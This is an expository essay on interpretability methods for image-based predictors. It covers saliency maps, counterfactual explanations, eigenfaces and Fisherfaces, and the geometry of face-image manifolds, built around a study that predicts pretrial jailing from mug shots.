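# Eigenfaces, generative models and counterfactual explanations of image-based predictors

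## What it means to explain a predictor that reads pixels

A neural network can learn to predict an outcome from a photograph, such as a person's age from a portrait, a tumour from a scan, or a judge's decision from the police photograph of a defendant. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the known outcomes. Nobody specifies which properties of the picture should count, so the network may predict well without its makers knowing which ones it uses. Explaining an image-based predictor means identifying and describing those properties.

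Eigenfaces are an old tool for summarising pictures of faces. Each is a pattern of light and dark that captures one of the main ways a set of face photographs varies. A newer approach uses a generative model, which learns from real images to produce new ones resembling them, to make a realistic altered face that the predictor scores differently. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan considered eigenfaces but chose the newer approach in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They had trained a network to predict, from the mug shot alone, whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant until trial, and they wanted to know what in the face drove the predictions. They dropped eigenfaces because of the geometry of face images.

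### Images as points

A greyscale image is a list of brightness values, one for each pixel. An image 512 pixels wide and 512 high has 262,144 of them, which can serve as the coordinates of a single point in a space of 262,144 dimensions, called pixel space. Colour triples the number of coordinates. Every image of that size is a point in pixel space, including every face and every page of print, but nearly all the points are images of static. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible greyscale images has more than 631,000 digits. The mug shots measured 400 by 480 pixels, and Ludwig and Mullainathan padded them with black to 512 by 512 because some of their software required it. In greyscale, 70,144 of the coordinates would therefore have the same value in every photograph.

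Distance in pixel space is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Shifting a portrait a few pixels to the left changes a great many coordinates, but a person still sees the same picture.

A predictor is a function on pixel space that takes a list of pixel values x and returns a score m(x). For the mug shots, the score is the predicted probability that the judge jails the person shown.

### Why the weights do not help

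With simpler data, one can often read an explanation directly from the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear model predicts a student's mathematics grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the number of points by which the student's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should therefore get about 10.46 in mathematics, and each further point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). A three-layer neural network using all the available attributes cuts the mean squared error on new students from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted this way. A large weight in its first layer might raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the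 other weights.

Each input to that network still has a fixed meaning, such as age or a grade, but a pixel in a photograph does not. The pixel in row 200, column 250 falls on a cheekbone in one mug shot, on a nostril in the next and on the grey wall in a third. Even a purely linear model of the pixels would have 262,144 coefficients, none of them about anything that people have a word for. Ludwig and Mullainathan ask, "if we knew m(x) weighted a particular pixel, what have we learned?" They also point out that coefficients can be unstable even in ordinary tables. When two variables are highly correlated, the weight may move from one to the other between samples while the predictions barely change. The same can happen with pixels, because neighbouring ones are usually very highly correlated.

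Looking deeper inside the network for something more meaningful than a pixel is also difficult, because a single unit can respond to unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a case in which one unit of an image network responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees.

### Where, what and which way

The best-known way around the problem is to draw the weights as a picture. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines a saliency map as a picture of the gradient of the predictor's score with respect to every input pixel. The brighter a pixel in the map, the more a small change there would move the score. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, so a saliency map can be read as a picture of pixel weights that hold near one particular image. Drawing the weights helps because the eye groups thousands of neighbouring ones into a region. If the predictor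 separates cats from dogs, the map might highlight the ears, eyes and whiskers, which is enough for many purposes.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested saliency maps on age, a property that everyone already understands. They trained a network to predict a defendant's age from the mug shot and drew the saliency map for a representative face. Age shows in almost every part of a face, and the map highlighted almost the whole face.

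Even a sharper saliency map would leave out what people most want to know, which is how a highlighted feature affects the prediction. If the map highlights a cat's whiskers, it doesn't show whether the cat would look more like a dog if they were longer, shorter or more even in length. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the gap between "where" and "what", and warns that people left to guess the "what" may guess wrongly. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a highlighted patch could stand for "bird beak" or merely for "bright area". It also notes that saliency maps can shift with noise in the input or small changes in the model. Better algorithms may fix this instability, but the "what" will still be missing because the map contains only locations. The underlying gradient holds a little more, since its sign shows whether to make each pixel brighter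 or darker, but someone would still have to recognise "longer whiskers" in a quarter of a million small brightness changes.

Another aim is to find a feature that can be named. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, treat such a feature as a function h(x) that measures one describable thing in each image, for instance whether the person has a beard. Given h, one can measure it on many photographs and see how closely it tracks m(x). *CE-FAM* (2025), which explains image classifiers by concepts, objects that saliency maps only highlight regions and leave the user to interpret them. But somebody has to think of a named feature before it can be tested. Dell and Rambachan note that people recognise a good hypothesis when they see it but cannot list all the candidates beforehand. In the mug-shot study, demographics, facial traits known from psychology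 and people's own guesses together accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the predictor's scores.

The remaining option is to show how the image would have to change. This involves generating a second image that is close to the first but gets a higher or lower score from the predictor, then asking people to describe the differences. Nobody needs to list features in advance, and the comparison shows both where the image changed and in which direction. Comparing two real photographs with different scores would be much less informative, because any two real faces also differ in age, hair, lighting and much else that has no bearing on the score.

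### Counterfactual explanations

The altered picture is an example of a counterfactual explanation, an idea that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, developed for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their model case is a refused loan: the applicant's income was £30,000, and with £45,000 the bank would have lent the money. In general, such an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values, and everything else constant, it would have returned p′. The ideal one changes as little as possible. To find it, one searches for the input x′ that minimises

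λ(m(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the score wanted, d measures the distance from the original x, and λ grows until m(x′) is close enough to y′.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they searched for the closest inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. With ordinary squared distance, and race held at its recorded value, the search returned a grade average of −1.6, which no student has. Grade averages span a narrow range, so this distance treats even an absurd change in one as small. When they scaled each variable by its typical spread and used a distance that favours changing few variables, the search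 found a counterfactual that also made the prediction average, but it left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

The definition extends easily to images. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts any image that changes the classification and judges its quality by its similarity to the original. The problem of the impossible student also arises with images, in a worse form, because the nearest image with a different score is often an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to a person although the predictor's output has changed sharply. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original, and that the method needed further research before anyone could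 rely on it for images. The generative approach is an attempt to meet the "possible world" condition.

Even a realistic counterfactual shows only that the score depends on the features it changes; the score may still depend on features it leaves alone. In the law-school data, the closest counterfactuals for the Black students included a change of race, while those for the white students did not, although the same network scored them all.

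### The predictor and the world

Altering a picture and recomputing m(x) is an experiment that supports conclusions about the predictor. Wachter and colleagues compare it to describing someone's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". For example, a person may trust a stranger for being a Capricorn, and we can report this correctly without endorsing astrology.

Predictors routinely rely on such associations, because an association is enough for prediction. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), wet ground today helps forecast tomorrow's weather, but hosing down the street will not bring rain. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that a real intervention on one variable may also change other model inputs, which the explanation holds fixed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that auditing a model and learning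 about the world are separate goals that research on interpretation often treats as one. In their view, even methods built for learning about the world reveal only associations unless one adds further assumptions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan raise the possibility that localities might differ both in how often they jail people and in the background they use for mug shots. A faithful altered image would then change the wall behind the defendant, because the predictor uses it, even though judges don't jail people because of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that their network predicts what judges do, not how defendants will behave. They leave it to field experiments to determine whether the facial features they found actually cause judges to jail people.

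### The argument against eigenfaces

Ludwig and Mullainathan want an algorithm to find the signal and people to name it. They first consider writing down mathematically the set of all interpretable functions and searching within it, and dismiss this as typically impossible. Then come eigenfaces, and the argument takes only a few sentences. In its original order it runs like this:

1. A low-dimensional summary of face images might offer insight. Eigenfaces are such a summary, but they "turn out not to provide much useful insight for our purposes". The top nine for the mug shots explain 62% of the variation in the images.
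2. The reason is "in some sense" obvious: actual faces are unlikely to be a linear subspace of pixel space. A linear subspace is a set of points closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane through the origin.
3. If one linearly interpolated two faces, the result would not look like a face. Interpolating means mixing the two images pixel by pixel, as (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1.
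4. Some other approach is therefore necessary, and the one they adopt uses generative models to make counterfactual explanations.

Step 1 is an observation from working with data, step 2 is a tentative explanation of it, and anyone with two photographs can check step 3. How far are faces from forming a linear subspace, and is a blend of two mug shots, all frontal and in the same format, really so unlike a face? The steps could also all be true without supporting one another. Eigenfaces depend only on how the pixels vary, not on m(x), so they might be uninformative about the predictor for that reason alone, whatever the shape of the set of faces.

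The passage does not give enough support for the move to step 4. An eigenface summarises a collection of images, while a counterfactual alters one of them, so the failure of eigenfaces does not show that counterfactuals are needed. Dell and Rambachan give a different argument for the generative model, which Ludwig and Mullainathan also give later in their article. They change a mug shot's pixels in the direction that most raises the score, and the result is no longer a face. On this account, real faces occupy a low-dimensional manifold, a thin and generally curved surface within pixel space, and almost every direction leads off it. This argument is stronger and does not involve eigenfaces, but it requires the surface to be curved. If the surface were flat, one could use eigenfaces to project each altered image back onto it with elementary algebra.

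Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that their procedure can change only what the generative model can depict, and they leave open the general conditions under which it works. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that methods of this kind often neglect the classifier's internal features and decision boundaries in trying to produce plausible images. If they are right, a convincing altered face may reflect the generator as much as the predictor it is supposed to explain.

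## How eigenfaces work and why they reveal little about a predictor

Eigenfaces come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions along which a large set of measurements varies most. When the measurements are the pixels of face photographs, each direction is a list of pixel values and can be displayed as a picture. The calculation does not use the predictor's score m(x). Leaving the score out does no harm when the aim is to store or recognise faces, as it was for the researchers who developed the method, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to explain m(x).

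### From photographs to eigenfaces

The calculation requires photographs aligned so that a given pixel falls on roughly the same part of every face. Otherwise the largest differences between photographs would reflect where people were standing. Each of the M photographs is a list of N pixel values. Averaging the lists gives the mean face, x̄, and subtracting the mean face from a photograph xᵢ leaves its deviation, φᵢ = xᵢ − x̄.

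The next step is to calculate the covariance matrix of the deviations,

C = (1/M) Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

a table with one row and one column for every pixel. The entry for two pixels is large and positive if they tend to be bright in the same photographs. The eigenfaces are the eigenvectors of C, the directions u that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu. The stretching factor λ, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the photographs along u, and the eigenface with the largest eigenvalue comes first. Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam (2004), in *Face Recognition in Subspaces*, define the same directions without matrices. The first principal component is the linear combination of pixels with the greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance available at right angles to all the earlier ones.

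Keeping only the first k eigenfaces gives an approximation to any face:

x ≈ x̄ + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₖuₖ, with aⱼ = uⱼᵀ(x − x̄).

To find aⱼ, one multiplies the deviation by the eigenface pixel by pixel and adds up the products. The numbers a₁ to aₖ are the face's eigenface coordinates. No other choice of k directions reproduces the original photographs with a smaller average squared error. Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam call the question of how large k should be largely unsolved. A common rule is to stop where the sorted eigenvalues drop sharply.

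The covariance matrix is enormous. For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels it has 16,384 rows and as many columns, or about 268 million entries. Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, considered finding its eigenvectors "beyond the power of currently envisaged computers". They had only 115 photographs, however, and M photographs can vary around their mean in at most M − 1 directions, so nearly all the eigenvalues had to be zero. To find the rest, let A be the matrix whose columns are the deviations. Then C is AAᵀ divided by M, and the much smaller matrix AᵀA has only M rows and M columns. If v is an eigenvector of the small matrix, then

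AᵀAv = μv,

and multiplying both sides by A gives

AAᵀ(Av) = μ(Av).

So Av is an eigenvector of the large matrix, and we can find it without computing that matrix. With 115 photographs, the small matrix has 13,225 entries. *Eigenimages*, a Stanford lecture (Girod, 2013), teaches this shortcut as the Sirovich and Kirby algorithm. The shortcut also shows that an eigenface, Av, is a weighted sum of the deviations, with some added and others subtracted.

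### Compression and recognition

Sirovich and Kirby wanted to store pictures of faces compactly. They photographed passing students at Brown University, nearly all of them male undergraduates, and restricted the group to smooth-skinned white men to keep it uniform. They used cross-hairs on a monitor to line up each face by its axis of symmetry and pupils, and adjusted the camera until all the faces were equally wide. Because the light changed with the time of day, they divided each picture by the brightness of two small patches high on the cheeks.

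Most of their results concern pictures cropped to the eyes and nose. About 40 coordinates reproduced one to within 3% error, where the original format needed 16,384 grey-level values. (Later authors sometimes give the error as 2%.) Whole faces needed more components, though the researchers estimated that fewer than 100 would be enough for a likeness. They also tested the method on three people from outside the set. With 40 components, the error was 3.9% for one woman and 2.4% for another, although the set contained no women. It was 7.8% for the third person, whom they deliberately photographed in poor light. They counted this as a success too, and it was one for compression, but in this tiny test the method handled a change of lighting less well than a change of sex.

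In *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, Turk and Pentland (1991) applied the method to identifying people. They reasoned that if a few coordinates are enough to rebuild a face, comparing coordinates might be enough to recognise it. They photographed 16 people in every combination of three head positions, three head sizes and three kinds of lighting, and stored each picture at six resolutions, for a total of more than 2,500 images. They computed seven eigenfaces from 16 training images, one of each person, all taken under the same conditions. The program assigned every other image to the person whose seven coordinates were closest to its own.

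The system named the right person in about 96% of cases when the lighting differed from the training set, 85% when the head position differed and 64% when the size differed. Changes in size reduced accuracy the most because the pixels of a larger head no longer line up with those of the eigenfaces. All 16 training images had the same lighting, so the seven eigenfaces had almost no lighting differences to capture and mostly recorded differences between people. A training set with mixed lighting would have produced different eigenfaces, so the high accuracy under new lighting does not conflict with the trouble that Sirovich and Kirby had.

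Two practical problems Turk and Pentland met also matter for explanation. First, the calculation does not separate a face from its background, and in their experiments the background made up a significant part of the image that the program used to tell people apart. They suggested fading out everything but the middle of the image. Second, countless images share the same seven coordinates, and many look nothing like a face. The program could detect these by measuring how much of an image the eigenfaces did not reproduce. Two of the training faces scored 29.8 and 58.5 on this measure, and an image that was not a face scored 5,217.4.

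Neither application requires knowing what an eigenface depicts. Turk's doctoral thesis, *Interactive-Time Vision* (1991), describes eigenfaces as a holistic representation that need not correspond to eyes, ears or noses. This helps with recognition because nobody has to decide in advance which features to measure, and a₃ only has to be about the same in two pictures of one person. An explanation also requires knowing what a₃ represents.

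### Regressing the score on the coordinates

There is a natural way to use eigenfaces on a predictor all the same. One computes the coordinates a₁ to aₖ for a large number of photographs, runs the predictor on the same photographs, and fits the regression

m(x) ≈ b₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₖaₖ.

If the fit is good, the analyst displays the eigenfaces that contribute most and tries to describe them. Regressing on eigenface coordinates has an advantage over regressing on pixels, because the coordinates, unlike neighbouring pixels, are uncorrelated across the photographs used to compute the eigenfaces. Each coordinate therefore contributes a separate amount, bⱼ²λⱼ, to the variance of the fitted score.

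Principal component analysis ranks components by variance, so keeping only the top k can discard the ones that explain the predictor's score. Suppose that a set of photographs differs only in lighting and grooming, which are unrelated and lie at right angles in pixel space. Lighting has variance 100, grooming has variance 1, and the predictor's score m(x) equals the amount of grooming. The first component is then lighting, which holds 100/101, or 99%, of the total variance. An analyst who keeps only that component discards just 1% of the variation in the images, but the regression gives b₁ = 0 and explains none of the variation in the score, which depends entirely on the discarded component.

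In this example, adding the second component gives a perfect fit. In real photographs, the signal could be in the fifth component or the five-hundredth, and the eigenvalues don't show which. One could keep many components and select those that correlate with m(x), provided one checks the result on new photographs. Without that check, keeping every component is useless, because M − 1 coordinates and a constant can fit any M scores perfectly, even random numbers.

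The leading components of face photographs are probably the wrong ones for explaining a predictor. A component's variance adds up brightness changes over all the pixels, so the leading components mostly capture changes that strongly affect large areas. Stubble or slight puffiness under the eyes changes a few pixels slightly, while lighting changes almost all of them. *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) cites a finding by Moses, Adini and Ullman that changes in lighting and viewing direction nearly always alter an image more than replacing the person does. Some researchers had suggested discarding the first three components to remove the effects of lighting. Belhumeur and colleagues reply that those components are unlikely to contain only lighting, so discarding them would also lose useful information.

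The mug shots are more uniform than most collections. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe defendants who face the camera from a standard distance, in front of a flat grey wall, without hats or glasses, which should reduce variation in pose and background. But part of the defendant's shirt is usually visible, and changing it from white to black changes a large block of pixels at once, as does changing hair or skin tone. Some of these differences may affect the predictor's score, but the variance doesn't show whether they do.

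### Why an eigenface is hard to read

Even if the regression picks out an eigenface that tracks m(x) closely, the picture can still be misleading, because principal components must be orthogonal to one another and facial features need not be.

Two pixels are enough to show this, one on the cheek and one on the forehead. Brighter light raises both equally, while a clean shave brightens only the cheek:

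cheek = lighting + grooming, forehead = lighting.

The variances are again 100 for lighting and 1 for grooming. A faithful picture of grooming would show only the cheek changing. The first component is almost exactly the two pixels brightening together. The second has to be at right angles to the first, which in two dimensions means that the cheek gets brighter and the forehead gets darker by about the same amount. If m(x) equals grooming, the coordinate of this second component accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the score. The forehead is in the component only to cancel out the lighting, but anyone who looked at the picture would conclude that the predictor responds to dark foreheads.

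With thousands of pixels and dozens of features, the same constraint produces patterns that cover the whole face. Turk and Pentland describe an eigenface as "a sort of ghostly face" that departs from plain grey wherever the training faces differ. Features also blend when two unrelated ones have the same variance. Any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane then fits the definition of principal components as well as the features themselves do, so the calculation returns an arbitrary mixture.

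Dell and Rambachan report a similar difficulty with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which modern pretrained models represent a text or an image. A single direction in an embedding often combines several concepts, like an index, so comparing examples along it mixes many candidate explanations. They still see a use for representations learned without the outcome. When there are millions of images but few have known outcomes, one can learn the representation from all the images and use the outcomes only to select directions. Eigenfaces followed by a regression are a simple linear version of this strategy. They note that there has been little systematic comparison of such choices, so how this strategy compares with training a predictor directly is an open question.

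### The 62% figure

Ludwig and Mullainathan report that their top nine eigenfaces capture 62% of the variation in their images. This is considerable compression, since nine numbers replace the 192,000 pixels of a photograph, but the likeness is less impressive. The remaining variance is 38%, and typical distance scales with the square root of variance, which is coincidentally also about 0.62. A mug shot rebuilt from its nine coordinates is therefore typically still about 62% as far from the original, in pixel space, as the mean face is.

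Neither number constrains how much of m(x) the nine components capture, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. In the example with lighting and grooming, a component with 99% of the image variance captured none of the signal, but it would have captured all of it if the predictor had depended on lighting instead.

A regression of m(x) on the nine coordinates would have given the answer with little work, since the photographs, scores and eigenfaces were already available. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran many such regressions on features that people had rated by eye, but the methods appendix to the 2023 working-paper version of their article describes no such test for eigenfaces. In the appendix, they display the nine pictures and briefly note that eigenfaces adequately reduce the statistical complexity of the images but do not provide "any interpretable insights for our analysis".

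This judgement seems to come from inspecting the pictures. It is probably correct, given how eigenfaces are computed, but it leaves two possibilities open. The nine coordinates might hardly predict m(x), in which case the information the predictor uses is not in these eigenfaces but in later components or in no linear component. Or they might predict m(x) well and only be hard to interpret.

### Letting the score choose the directions

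A defender of linear methods can reply that the ranking problem has been solvable for decades. Instead of looking for the directions with the most variance, one looks for the directions that matter to the outcome. Belhumeur and colleagues did this for recognition with a method they named Fisherfaces, after the statistician Ronald Fisher, who devised the underlying technique in 1936. It divides the photographs into groups, which in their case were the different people, and chooses the direction w that maximises the ratio

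(wᵀBw) / (wᵀSw),

where B measures how far apart the group averages are and S measures the scatter within the groups. Lighting varies a great deal among pictures of the same person, so it makes the denominator large and the method avoids it. To illustrate, they drew 20 points in a plane, in two groups that each lay near a line. Projecting the points onto the first principal component smeared the groups together, while Fisher's direction kept them apart. In tests on 330 images of five people under systematically varied light, and on 176 images with changes of both light and expression, Fisherfaces made fewer errors than eigenfaces. They made no claim about much larger collections.

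For a predictor, the groups could be the photographs with high scores and those with low scores. In the first example, lighting and grooming were at right angles. If the two groups lie 0.8 above and 0.8 below the average in grooming, then 0.64 of the grooming variance of 1 is between the groups and 0.36 is within them, a ratio of about 1.8. None of the lighting variance of 100 is between the groups, so the ratio for lighting is 0. Fisher's method therefore selects grooming, however small its share of the pixel variance.

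Partial least squares is a related method that needs no groups. It builds directions one at a time, starting with the one whose coordinate has the largest covariance with m(x). In the same example, this first direction is also grooming if there are enough photographs. Covariance still depends partly on variance, so a nuisance that varies a lot can have a large covariance with the score by chance. With 100 photographs, the chance covariance between lighting and the score is typically about 1, as large as the real covariance of grooming. With 10,000, it shrinks to about 0.1.

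These methods fix the ranking problem, so the fact that eigenfaces are computed without m(x) is not a reason to give up on linear methods. Their results are still difficult to interpret. In the example with one cheek pixel and one forehead pixel, Fisher's method gives the two equal and opposite weights, as the second eigenface nearly did, because subtracting the forehead is the only way to remove the lighting. The resulting direction predicts the score well, but its image wrongly includes the forehead. The first direction of partial least squares correctly shows the cheek alone, but it explains only 1% of the score because lighting dominates the cheek's brightness. The method needs a second direction to explain the rest, and that direction includes the forehead again.

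Fisher's method also yields at most c − 1 directions for c groups, so a yes-or-no outcome such as jail or release gives exactly one. If a predictor relied on both grooming and the width of the face, a single picture would have to show both, and the reader would have to separate them. Dividing the scores into five bands would allow up to four directions, but each might not correspond to one describable feature.

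Images also have so many pixels that these methods can find patterns in noise. Belhumeur and colleagues point out that when there are more pixels than photographs, one can choose directions that reduce the scatter within every group to exactly zero. They therefore apply principal component analysis first, dropping just enough of the smallest components to make the ratio well defined. The mug-shot study had 23,138 training images of 192,000 pixels each, so it would have faced the same problem.

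The most basic limit of all these methods is that they are linear. Whether the directions come from eigenfaces, Fisher's ratio or partial least squares, the fitted score has the form b₀ + wᵀ(x − x̄). For the eigenface regression, w is b₁u₁ + … + bₖuₖ. The result is one fixed weight for each pixel, which is the kind of explanation that was hard to interpret in the first place. Ludwig and Mullainathan say they used a neural network because a simple linear function of the pixels would be of little use, since the meaning of one pixel's shading depends on the others. A dark patch on the jaw may be a beard on one man and a shadow on another, and a network can treat the two differently, while a linear summary gives the patch the same weight in both photographs. The most efficient way to raise the fitted score is to add a multiple of w to the image, which lays the same pattern of light and dark over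 every face, bearded or clean-shaven.

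## Why face images do not form a linear subspace

The claim that face images do not form a linear subspace is strictly true, but the same is true of every set of photographs except the one containing only the all-black image. A subspace contains every multiple of each of its members. Multiplying a face image by zero gives the all-black image, and multiplying it by −1 gives an image with negative brightness, which no camera can record. Ludwig and Mullainathan presumably meant the claim less literally.

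The usual assumption behind eigenfaces, as Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam state it, is too strong if taken literally. It is that faces form a linear subspace once one subtracts the mean face from every image. In the original pixel coordinates, this makes the set of faces a flat, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the all-black image. A flat has no edges, so repeatedly doubling a face's deviation from the mean would have to produce more faces, but after a few doublings some pixels would be darker than black.

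The set of face photographs might still have two weaker properties. It might lie on or close to a flat with few dimensions, so that a short list of eigenface coordinates reproduces every photograph fairly well. It might also be convex, which means that any blend of two members is also a member. A set can have either property without the other. The points of a circle all lie in a plane, but halfway between two opposite points is the centre, which is not on the circle. The set of all possible images of a given size is convex, since blending two images always gives an image, but it extends in every direction of pixel space, and no flat with fewer dimensions comes close to all of it.

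Blending two faces, as Ludwig and Mullainathan do, tests whether the set of face images is convex. If the blend is not a face, the set is not convex, so it cannot be a linear or affine subspace. The set may still lie inside a low-dimensional affine subspace, as a circle lies in a plane, so a blend that is not a face does not show that eigenfaces summarise the photographs badly.

### One bright pixel

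The smallest useful example has four pixels in a row, one white and three black. There are four such images:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1).

The midpoint of the first two images is (½, ½, 0, 0), which has two dim pixels and is not in the set. The midpoints of the other pairs are outside the set for the same reason.

The position of the white pixel is the only thing that varies in this family of four-pixel images, but principal component analysis does not recover it as a single component. The mean image is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the covariance matrix has 3/16 in each diagonal entry and −1/16 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are ¼, ¼, ¼ and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to all four pixels brightening together, which never happens because the total brightness is always 1. The other three components have equal variance, so their directions are arbitrary.

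Nine components keep less of the variance when the row is longer. With 100 pixels there are 99 equal components, so the top nine keep 9/99 of the variance, or about 9%. Reproducing the images exactly takes 99 coordinates, although one number, the position on the row, is enough to specify each image.

The top nine components of the mug shots keep much more of the variance, 62%, so a good part of the variation among them lies near a flat. But a low share would not prove curvature, because eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish one feature that moves from many features that vary in place. A panel of 100 lamps, each with its own dimmer and all varying by the same amount, also gives 100 equal components, yet any blend of two lighting patterns on the panel is another possible pattern.

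### Moving edges

Photographs of faces contain many edges, such as the line between hair and forehead. If a strip of pixels is white on one side of an edge and black on the other, each pixel switches only once as the edge slides past. Moving the edge from pixel 10 to pixel 20 changes ten pixels, and moving it from 30 to 40 changes ten others. Multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero, which means the two changes are at right angles in pixel space. Ettinger, Sarig and Yomdin point out in *Linear versus Non-linear Acquisition of Step-Functions* that this is true of any two separate moves of the edge, so the strip traces a curve through pixel space that constantly turns in new directions. They also show that the same holds in a two-dimensional picture for any uniform region that grows, which would include the forehead under a receding hairline if skin and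 hair each had one even shade.

Arbes, Greif and Urban (2023), in *The Kolmogorov N-width for linear transport*, derive the exact error that the best possible N-dimensional subspace leaves. For a sharp edge such as this, the error is close to 2/(π√N) of the picture's root-mean-square brightness, with black as −1 and white as 1. Ten components leave an error of about 20%, while reaching 2% takes 1,000 components and reaching 1% takes about 4,000. No other choice of components would lower these numbers.

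The best components are sine and cosine waves. When Arbes and colleagues ran the numerical equivalent of principal component analysis on many shifted copies of the edge, they got the same waves, apart from sideways shifts. Someone looking at these waves would see ripples across the whole strip and might not realize that the pictures differ only in the position of one edge. Recording that position directly takes far less data. For an error of 1%, the formulas of Ettinger and colleagues give about 13 bits for the position, compared with at least 625 component weights.

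Sharpness causes the difficulty as much as movement does. If brightness instead falls steadily to a dark line and rises steadily again, with no jump, the formula of Arbes and colleagues gives an error of only about 1.3% with ten components. For very smooth profiles, the error shrinks exponentially as components are added. Outlines that change shape in two dimensions are harder to approximate than a sliding edge. For these, *Nonlinear approximation spaces for inverse problems* (2022) gives n^(−1/4) as the best rate for any linear method with n components, so halving the error takes 16 times as many components.

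Varying a few continuous settings, such as the position of an object or the angle of a head, generates a family of images that forms an image manifold. If the manifold is smooth, any small piece of it is nearly flat, so linear methods work locally even where they fail overall. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, found that families of images with sharp moving edges lack even this local flatness. When a white disc slides a short distance over a black background, the number of pixels that change is proportional to the length of the slide. The squared distance between the two images in pixel space is proportional to that number, so the distance itself is proportional to the square root of the slide's length. A slide one hundredth as long therefore changes the image one tenth as much. The ratio of image change to slide length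 grows without limit as the slide shrinks, so the manifold has no tangent, the straight direction that a smooth curve follows at close range.

Wakin and colleagues checked this by using principal component analysis to fit planes to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the sliding disc's image manifold. Halving the neighbourhood from 1/4 to 1/8 turned the plane by about 30 degrees. They report that the turning continues down to the finest scale, though in a picture made of pixels it has to stop eventually. Blurring the pictures makes the manifold smooth. They also describe kinks where one object hides another's edge, as when a face of a rotating cube goes out of view. An ear disappearing behind a cheek as the head turns should produce the same effect.

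A portrait is a milder case than a white disc on black, because cheeks and foreheads shade gradually and lenses soften every edge a little. But eyelids, nostrils, hairlines and collars are still sharp enough to cause problems. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) concludes that a linear approximation can be inaccurate even between neighbouring images. It proposes an alternative based on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved.

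### Counting the dimensions

The 100 images of the row of pixels have a linear dimension of 99, since no lower-dimensional flat contains them all, but one number is enough to specify each image. The intrinsic dimension of a continuous family is the number of coordinates needed to describe variation close to a given image. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) makes the same distinction and notes that the linear dimension can be as large as that of the whole space when the causes of variation are highly entangled. A large gap between the two dimensions is a sign of curvature.

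Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. One estimator, TwoNN, divides each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the volume within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d, so the median ratio should be 2^(1/d). This is 2 on a line, about 1.07 in 10 dimensions, about 1.007 in 100 and about 1.005 in 150. Because the ratio changes so little between high dimensions, small disturbances in the distances can change a high estimate a great deal.

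The estimate also depends on how many neighbours a method uses. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere. As the neighbourhoods grew, the estimates rose for one method and fell for three others. A newer type of estimate uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative model that learns to remove noise from images. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. It describes earlier maximum-likelihood estimates for image collections as severely too low.

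Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, explain some of the disagreement: estimates based on distances tend to be too low, and those based on angles between neighbours too high. Differences in contrast between images distort both. In an artificial data set with 70 dimensions and points of varying amplitude, the numerical counterpart of contrast, the estimator DANCo gave 22.8. Changing how it handled angles raised the estimate to 66.7, and dividing out the known amplitudes gave 71.9. Huang and colleagues saw signs of the same distortion in two large collections of natural photographs.

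Sharp edges should add a further error to dimension estimates that count neighbours. When an edge slides across an image, the distance between the original and shifted images grows with the square root of the shift. The number of edge positions within a distance r therefore grows as r², as it does on a surface, so these methods would give an estimate of two dimensions for a family that has one.

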